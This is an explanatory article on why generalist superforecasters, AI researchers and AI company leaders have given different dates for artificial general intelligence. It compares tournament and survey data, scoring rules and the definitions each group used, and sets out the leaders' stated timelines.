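# Why generalist superforecasters have placed AGI later than AI researchers and lab insiders

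## The three groups and how their forecasts are made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival come mainly from AI specialists, people who run or work for the companies building the most capable systems, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of predicting political and economic events unusually well. In a 2022 tournament, the organisers defined "advanced AI" by four tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and game-playing. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters expected it about fourteen years later than the AI specialists did. By spring 2026, superforecasters were giving about the same dates as a broad panel of experts, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute,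 2026). Leaders of AI companies have named much earlier dates than either group.

Much of the later argument depends on how the organisers of each study chose their forecasters, what they asked them and how they rewarded good answers. Readers can check these details, even though nobody can yet tell who is right about 2050.

### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year with thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year it named the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people began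 the first year, and that 60 of the best were then selected to work together in five elite teams.

A second route opened later through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment, a company Tetlock co-founded. The company recruits from the site's top performers, using criteria that include accuracy and the quality of their comments. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the professional network at nearly 200 people. Most superforecasters earned the title through the IARPA tournament.

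The first two years of that tournament had 199 questions, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. These questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. The full four years had more than 500 questions, on subjects including changes of leadership, international negotiations, pandemics and economic shifts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and that frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

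The skill seems to be real, because the first year's winners did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had only been lucky. They were working in elite teams by then, which helped, so their later scores reflect both skill and teamwork. But the selection did not test knowledge of AI, and a forecast made in 2022 about 2050 has a horizon roughly a hundred times longer than that of the average tournament question. Hadshar, who wrote with the tournament's organisers, concedes there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects or long horizons.

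The Good Judgment Project also taught a method that matters for forecasting AGI. Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready by Christmas. It could ask how twenty neighbours fared with similar jobs. Those twenty jobs are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. If six of them finished on time, the *base rate* is 30%. Starting from that 30% is taking the *outside view*. The *inside view* works from the details of the case itself, such as the builder's schedule, the delivery date for the cupboards and the electrician's holiday, and may well give 80%.

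The project trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before the particulars of the case. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists use of the outside view among the habits associated with accuracy. However, equally sensible reference classes can give different forecasts. In the kitchen example, if the builder finished four of his last five jobs on time, using his own record as the reference class gives 80% instead of 30%. Mellers and colleagues also acknowledge that some events have no reference class.

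### Who counts as an expert

The "experts" cited in AGI forecasts can be very different groups of people. The oldest surveys were of published AI researchers. The largest, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, had 2,778 respondents in 2023, who had all published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. The 2022 edition drew on two venues and had 738 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey repeats almost identical questions each time and keeps several wordings of the same question, because apparently unimportant changes in phrasing affect the answers. The respondents know the technology at first hand, but they were not selected for forecasting skill, and their payment did not depend on being right.

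Most of the direct comparisons with superforecasters come from two mixed panels. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group whose collaborators include Tetlock, ran both.

The first is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, working in teams and writing out their reasons, and could win money for persuasive reasoning as well as for good forecasts. In the XPT's results for AI questions, "domain experts" means AI specialists only, while "all experts" also includes specialists in nuclear war, biological risk and existential risk in general.

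Only nine AI specialists answered the question about the date of advanced AI, against 32 to 34 superforecasters, so one side of the fourteen-year gap comes from nine people's forecasts. The wider set of about two dozen experts gave the same median year, which is somewhat reassuring. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, against 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That is a guess, but the XPT's experts were clearly not a random sample of their fields.

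The second panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that started in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers its tenth wave. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts over the first three waves, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers wanted experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Economists and policy specialists therefore make up more than half of LEAP's experts.

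Uneven response rates also skewed LEAP's sample. People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded, while employees of top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found that the headline results barely changed.

The third group, lab insiders, includes leaders and staff, who need to be considered separately. Some staff take part in LEAP, where 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They answer the same questions under the same rules as the rest of the panel. Twenty volunteers are weak evidence of what thousands of employees think, but their answers are forecasts in the ordinary sense.

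The leaders' views mostly come from essays and interviews. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but the statements they quote can be hard to treat as forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that 20% annual economic growth in the developing world was a dream scenario and perhaps a goal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI might one day help to cure all disease. A company leader may know things that no panelist knows, but these remarks can't be scored for accuracy because neither includes a probability or a deadline.

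### Probabilities, quantiles and medians

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 30% chance that X happens by 2040. For a quantity or a date, forecasters instead give *quantiles*, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 50th percentile is the *median*. For a date, it is the *median year*, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Readers can easily mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen in that year.

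Published forecasts are usually medians of individual medians. In LEAP, for example, each expert gave a median estimate of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median of those estimates was 18%. Such a figure doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. On this question, the typical expert's own range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was 9% to 28%, and the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. Across all the questions that allowed the comparison, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

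Some median dates assume that the event will happen. In spring 2026 LEAP asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the quartiles for the year were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The 2050 figure is therefore a conditional median, which is earlier than the unconditional one. Treating the group as a single forecaster gives a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%), which puts the unconditional median around 2057.

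### How scoring rewards honesty

Scoring a forecast requires *resolution criteria*, written rules for deciding whether the event happened. These rules are hard to write well. LEAP's organisers left a question about AI in school lessons out of their analysis because too many people had misunderstood it.

The IARPA tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that did not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says 90%. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

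A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from the forecasting site of that name, contrasts this with a naive rule under which the score is simply the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Take someone who believes that a minister has a 70% chance of resigning, and work out the average score she should expect from various answers:

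| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected naive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

She does best under the naive rule by claiming certainty, but under the Brier rule by saying 70%. If she believes *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 2(*p* − *q*)². The first term does not depend on *p*, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

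On this scale, answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.50. Superforecasters scored better than the other groups in the tournament's second year. They averaged 0.25 on forecasts made in a question's first week, compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the others, and 0.07 on forecasts made in the last week, compared with 0.16 to 0.26.

### Questions with no outcome yet

None of this helps soon with a question about 2050, because there is no outcome yet to enter into the formula as a 1 or 0. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first accuracy check, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The next batch resolves in 2030.

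The XPT's substitute was *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the procedure. Organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. Forecasters then get feedback within days, even on questions about the distant future. The teams cannot confer, but each knows that the other is able and diligent. The hope is that both will therefore try to find the true answer, as the easiest one to coordinate on. This can work only if the rules discourage collusion and lazy guessing.

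Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard, below the gold standard of real outcomes. They report that scores on the two standards correlate highly, at least in the short run. Nobody knows whether they still do over thirty years, and they could clearly diverge. A forecaster who privately expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the other team will say 2060 scores better by writing 2060. If both teams share a mistaken assumption, the scoring rewards them for forecasts that reflect it.

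LEAP's AGI question also depends on opinion, because it resolves by what panelists say at the time. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects her colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045. Forecasts of this kind are easy to misreport as forecasts of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first account of one such question, and readers discuss the correction under its *Introducing LEAP*.

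## How large the gap is, and between whom

The fourteen-year gap comes from a single question in the XPT. Forecasters predicted the year in which one AI system would first be able to do four things: pass for human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that when forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median year was 2060 and the AI specialists' was 2046. Both groups gave wide ranges around those years, and the ranges overlapped.

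The tournament also asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm by certain dates that AGI exists. The median answers were:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

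The groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI would arrive by 2050. The experts put the chance at a little under 50%, and the superforecasters put it at about 20%. All the groups, including the AI specialists, thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and likely by 2100.

### How firm the 2022 figures are

Only five AI specialists answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI. One XPT question, which the organisers asked twice in the same words, shows how much such small numbers can matter. The question was whether world output in some year before 2100 would be more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year. In the tournament, five AI specialists gave a median probability of 25%, against 2.75% for the superforecasters. In a follow-up survey over the next few months, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5%, against 3% for 78 superforecasters, which reduced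 the gap from ninefold to less than twofold.

Participants in the follow-up were not rewarded for accuracy and did not work in teams, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the larger group of specialists was much closer to the superforecasters than the five had been. The 58 experts of all kinds who answered the follow-up gave 10%.

The same survey asked how likely AGI was by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably deep change. Superforecasters gave 13%, AI specialists 20% and all experts 25%. The superforecasters were again the most sceptical, so the direction of the gap seems reliable, but its size depended heavily on the question and on who answered.

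Four months of discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI by 38%, but widened the spread of the AI specialists' estimates by 35%. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was therefore partly a consensus that formed during the tournament, while the specialists' date of 2046 was the midpoint of nine estimates that had moved further apart.

Other forecasters with good records expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did. On the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus median was 2040, on a question with stricter conditions than the XPT's. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It made that forecast in January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the timing may explain some of the difference.

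80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus users and Samotsvety's members both seem unusually interested in AI. They may know more about the subject, or may have taken it up because they already expected a lot from it. Either way, the 2022 disagreement was not simply between good forecasters and people who know about AI.

### Surveys of published AI researchers

The AI researcher surveys collect forecasts of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), there were 259 answers in 2016 and 1,714 in 2023.

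*Futures with Digital Minds* gives the median from the 2022 survey as 2050, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives it as 2060. The correct year is almost certainly 2060, because both works describe the next survey's median, 2047, as 13 years earlier.

The researchers' median hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys. The April 2026 review still uses the 2023 survey as the latest in the series, so the 2047 figure is about three years old. 80,000 Hours suspects that researchers would now give earlier dates.

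In 2022, superforecasters' median date for a machine passing the XPT's four tests was 2060. Researchers gave the same median for machines doing every job better and more cheaply than people, which could happen long after a machine passes those tests. Hadshar tried to make the two groups' forecasts comparable by using a model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did).

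Cotra's model gives a median of about 2080 for transformative AI when the superforecasters' answers replace some of her inputs. HLMI is arguably harder to build than transformative AI, so the superforecasters' implied date for HLMI would be later. The researcher surveys available at the time had medians between 2060 and 2068, which suggests a gap of at least 12 to 20 years, about as large as the gap within the XPT. This estimate is rough because the superforecasters supplied only some of the inputs and never endorsed the result.

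### Experts and superforecasters on the same panel

LEAP allows a better comparison because its experts and superforecasters answer identical questions in the same weeks, and because it has hundreds of experts instead of nine.

The first three waves, in 2025, covered topics such as AI's scores on mathematics problems and its share of electricity use. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups' answers on the 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. They found no statistically significant difference in 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%.

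Much of the disagreement is about a few subjects. About a third of the forecasts in which superforecasters expected less than experts did, six in all, are about self-driving cars. The median expert thought that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts only about drug discovery. They expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

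Across all 68 forecasts, the average difference was small. A randomly chosen expert would have predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. Because only 60 superforecasters took part, the tests may have missed some modest differences.

Differences between types of experts were even smaller. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists in pairs on each of these forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed statistically significant differences, while chance alone would produce about 20. Despite the reputations of both groups, people in the AI industry did not expect systematically faster progress than economists did. But few of the industry professionals worked at the leading laboratories, so the study could have missed a distinct view among laboratory staff.

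In April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts answered LEAP's question about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median year of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which had a median probability of 80% in each group, so the condition does not favour either side.

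The three-year difference is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, which spanned decades, so calling the superforecasters the more optimistic group now would overstate it. They did also give an earlier date for a nearer milestone, an AI model that completes software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Their median was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

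Some of this change happened within the panel. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much. These averages cover the same people, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the narrowing.

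A rough comparison with 2022 gives the same impression. That year, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026, the answers of LEAP's superforecasters, treated as a single forecaster's, implied a chance of more than 40% that a majority of the panel would affirm it by then (80% multiplied by a little over 50%). The experts' figures were about 46% in 2022 and 40% in 2026. The people and the definitions differ, so the exact changes mean little, but the superforecasters seem to have moved to where the experts already were.

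The main reason for caution is that the two surveys drew on different kinds of experts. The XPT's forecast of 2046 came from AI specialists, whereas more than half of LEAP's experts are economists and policy specialists. The institute's summary of the spring 2026 results treats the experts as one group. If the panel's computer scientists expect AGI much sooner than its economists do, part of the old gap could remain without showing in the expert median. The 2025 comparison between professions makes that unlikely, but it did not include a question about the date of AGI.

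### Company leaders

Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, and most of the dated statements they quote fit that summary. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI might exceed the intelligence of all humans by 2027 or 2028.

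Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is an exception to the summary. In August 2025 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away (2030 to 2035), possibly closer to five.

Hassabis has since shortened his forecast considerably. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, and two months later that it was three to five years away. By October he was saying two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also reports the new range. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which doesn't sound like an easier target than LEAP's.

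In his most recent dated forecast, a January 2026 essay that Fortune (2026) describes, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as the next one to two years. By this he means AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything" (quoted in Semafor). This puts the earliest dates at 2027 to 2028, about a year later than he had said in January 2025. In its statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, his company, Anthropic, expected AI of roughly this power possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

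OpenAI's leaders have largely stopped naming future dates for AGI. When the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) also quotes him describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, but Brockman said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

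Altman has talked instead about the *singularity*, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In July, ABC News reported his claim that it had arrived (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In an interview released in December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). These remarks contradict each other unless the word is being used very loosely, and neither is much use as a forecast.

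None of these leaders gave a median year, and "as soon as" describes an early possibility, so someone who says AGI could come as soon as 2028 might still have a median of 2035. But this can't explain most of the gap between the leaders and the LEAP panel. The typical LEAP expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance (80% multiplied by 25%) of arriving by 2039, which is ten years after the end of Hassabis's range.

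An earlier LEAP question came closer to what the leaders describe. In 2025, panelists estimated the chance that the panel would choose "rapid progress" from three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts gave it a 23% chance on average, and gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI remains a widely useful assistant. The 23% is not a probability of AGI by 2030, because the closest of the three scenarios may still match only loosely. Even so, most experts did not expect what the leaders were describing.

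Some forecasters outside the companies give timelines much closer to those of the leaders. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median was 2033 in February 2026, for a four-part definition that includes robotics. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that it was 2055 in January 2022. LEAP's panelists may also have changed their forecasts since they answered in the spring, before GPT-6 Astra was released and Hassabis shortened his estimate to two to three years.

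### The dates side by side

On the LEAP panel, the gap between superforecasters and experts has closed, but both groups still differ from the company leaders by about twenty years. The definitions in the table differ enough that only rows with the same definition can be compared directly.

| Group or person | Date asked | What had to happen | Median year, or the date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
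| AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | "Advanced AI": one system passes four tests | 2060 |
| XPT AI specialists | October 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 2046 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Four-part definition, including robotics | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
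| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", better than humans at essentially everything | As soon as 2027–2028; no median |
| Brockman (OpenAI) | September 2026 | AGI, without a fixed definition | Already here, in his personal view |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 2028–2029; no median |
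| Altman (OpenAI) | December 2026 | The "singularity", without a measurable threshold | No date; "on the eve" |

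## What counts as AGI, and how the question is worded

Superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders have mostly answered different questions about AGI, so part of the gap between them could come from the wording. The XPT's superforecasters answered several versions of the question within a few months, and their forecasts varied widely with the wording. In October 2022 they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In the follow-up survey, from November 2022 to February 2023, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070.

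### One group, several answers

Part of that drop makes sense, because "advanced AI" only had to pass four tests, while AGI in the follow-up survey had to fully replace human labour or change the economy just as deeply. A machine could pass an exam and learn a video game long before it could replace every nurse and electrician.

The organisers also asked about transformative AI, which they defined purely by the 15% growth threshold from the XPT's question about world output. Hadshar gives these medians from the follow-up survey:

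| Question | Superforecasters (78) | AI specialists (23) | All experts (58–59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070, meaning growth above 15% | 3.8% | 15% | 16% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100, with no mention of AI | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom two rows describe the same event, so the probability that it happens by 2100 should be at least as high as the probability that it happens by 2070. But the AI specialists' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a much smaller scale. The specialists' figure was four times the superforecasters' when the question included the label "transformative AI", and less than twice as high when it didn't.

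Answers also changed when people agreed or disagreed with a statement instead of giving a number. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these increases. The gap between the groups was 10 percentage points when they gave a number and 23 when they agreed or disagreed with the statement.

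The lack of rewards and teamwork in the follow-up might explain some of the lower forecasts. ChatGPT can't explain them, because it came out during the survey and should have raised the forecasts. The simplest explanation is that many forecasters had no settled date for AGI in mind and worked one out from whatever description they were given.

### Tasks or occupations

The effect is even larger in the AI researcher surveys, whose organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions. One was about HLMI, which requires machines to outdo human workers at every *task*. The other was about full automation of labour, which requires the same for every *occupation*. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

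Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations, a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but they were 69 years apart. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

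Nobody has fully explained why the answers to the two questions differ. The HLMI question included an assumption that no major disruption would hold up science, and the question about occupations did not. People who answered about occupations also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and to name a job that machines would take over late. In the study's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks, or may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

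The jobs that respondents named count somewhat against the idea about physical work. The largest group was in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and then healthcare, with management and the arts completing the top five. Most of these jobs need little dexterity.

In *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee suspects that people think of a "task" as something narrow and well specified, like the examples in the survey. If so, many researchers who gave dates for HLMI were imagining something well short of AGI. The author would also read 2116 as "maybe never" rather than as a literal date, because half the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, and the organisers extended the forecasts with curves that assume full automation is certain to happen eventually.

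Some evidence suggests that the HLMI date, 2047, is closer than the full-automation date to what researchers believe about their own work. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. At those rates, the median time to reach human-level performance would be 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

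The choice of question can determine which group looks more sceptical. The XPT superforecasters' date of 2060 matches the date researchers gave in 2022 for HLMI, but is a century earlier than the date researchers gave the same year for full automation.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. Half of the researchers gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its chances of existing within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. That difference is larger than the fourteen-year gap in the XPT, but it can't have caused the gap, because both XPT groups gave years for "advanced AI" and probabilities for the Bostrom question, and the superforecasters were more sceptical on both.

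### The other parts of a definition

Definitions of AGI also differ in how good the machine must be, whether it must do physical work, what it may cost and who judges the result.

| Definition | What AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT "advanced AI" | Pass four tests with one system | No | None | Public test results |
| XPT follow-up, AGI | Substitute fully for human labour, or change the economy as deeply | Yes, read literally | "Cheap" | Nothing; no scoring |
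| XPT follow-up, transformative AI | Coincide with growth above 15% | Not stated | None | Economic statistics |
| HLMI | Do every task better than workers | Yes, read literally | Cheaper than workers | Nothing; no scoring |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better than workers | Yes, read literally | Cheaper than workers | Nothing; no scoring |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | No | Five times human labour | A majority of panelists |
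| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not stated | None | Not stated |

The human standard used to define AGI ranges from ordinary to exceptional. A definition associated with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses the abilities of a well-educated individual. Its text calls this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and leaves out motor skills. The prediction market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses this definition. No single person could meet LEAP's standard, which is the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

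Growth above 15% is a different kind of requirement because businesses need time to put the technology to use before output can rise. Forecasters of all kinds seem to make this distinction. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Most respondents expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term.

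The XPT question required one system to pass all four tests: conversation, general knowledge, programming and a video game. Several XPT teams thought the combination was much harder than its parts. One argued that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities. A pass might therefore have to wait for a far more capable system, whose developers might not bother to show that it could play an old video game. The same team noted as a counterargument that Gato, a single Google DeepMind model, had already handled diverse tasks.

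AI models in 2026 can clearly answer questions across many fields and solve interview-style programming problems. In May 2026 the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person just over three hours, much longer than interview problems take. The conversation and video game requirements are harder to judge, because the question required a system that had been "trained, tested, and publicly known of". Someone has to run the two-hour test, and AI companies have little commercial reason to time a chatbot on a game from 1984, so the official date could easily fall years after a system first has the ability.

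LEAP's definition of AGI has a performance criterion, judged against professionals in 2025, and a cost criterion. Current models don't meet the performance criterion. A three-hour limit at 80% reliability rules out many professional projects, even in software. Later models do better, but the "every occupation" requirement is very hard to meet. The cost criterion looks easier to meet, since five times a professional's pay buys a lot of computing.

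The system must also be commercially available, so LEAP's question would remain unresolved if a company built AGI but kept it for internal use. A Forecasting Research Institute footnote adds some confusion by describing the target as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

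In one XPT question, Nick Bostrom decides whether AGI exists. This removes the need for a definition, but forecasters have to predict what will persuade him. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a possible obstacle, along with AGI turning out to be impossible. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050, higher than the 13% they gave for AGI by 2070 in the follow-up survey. They may have expected him to accept a system that could not fully replace human labour.

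A measured statistic leaves much less to argue about, but it covers less. World output does not measure AI, and METR's test covers only software. Letting the companies decide whether they have built AGI allows a broader question, but the answer is easier to dispute. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "No", which shows only that no major company made the claim that year.

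Claims of this kind have since become more common. Push to Talk, a newsletter about video games, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has begun telling people that AGI has been "achieved". It also quotes Lukas Donkers, a game developer who helped build the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. He thinks that AGI can't exist while the test remains unsolved, but that solving it would not prove that AGI exists. Someone would therefore still have to decide when AGI has arrived.

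### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP relies on its own panelists to judge which outcome occurred, which can make its forecasts easy to misread. Its 2025 question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 asked panelists to estimate "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of that scenario rather than the expected share of panelists choosing it.

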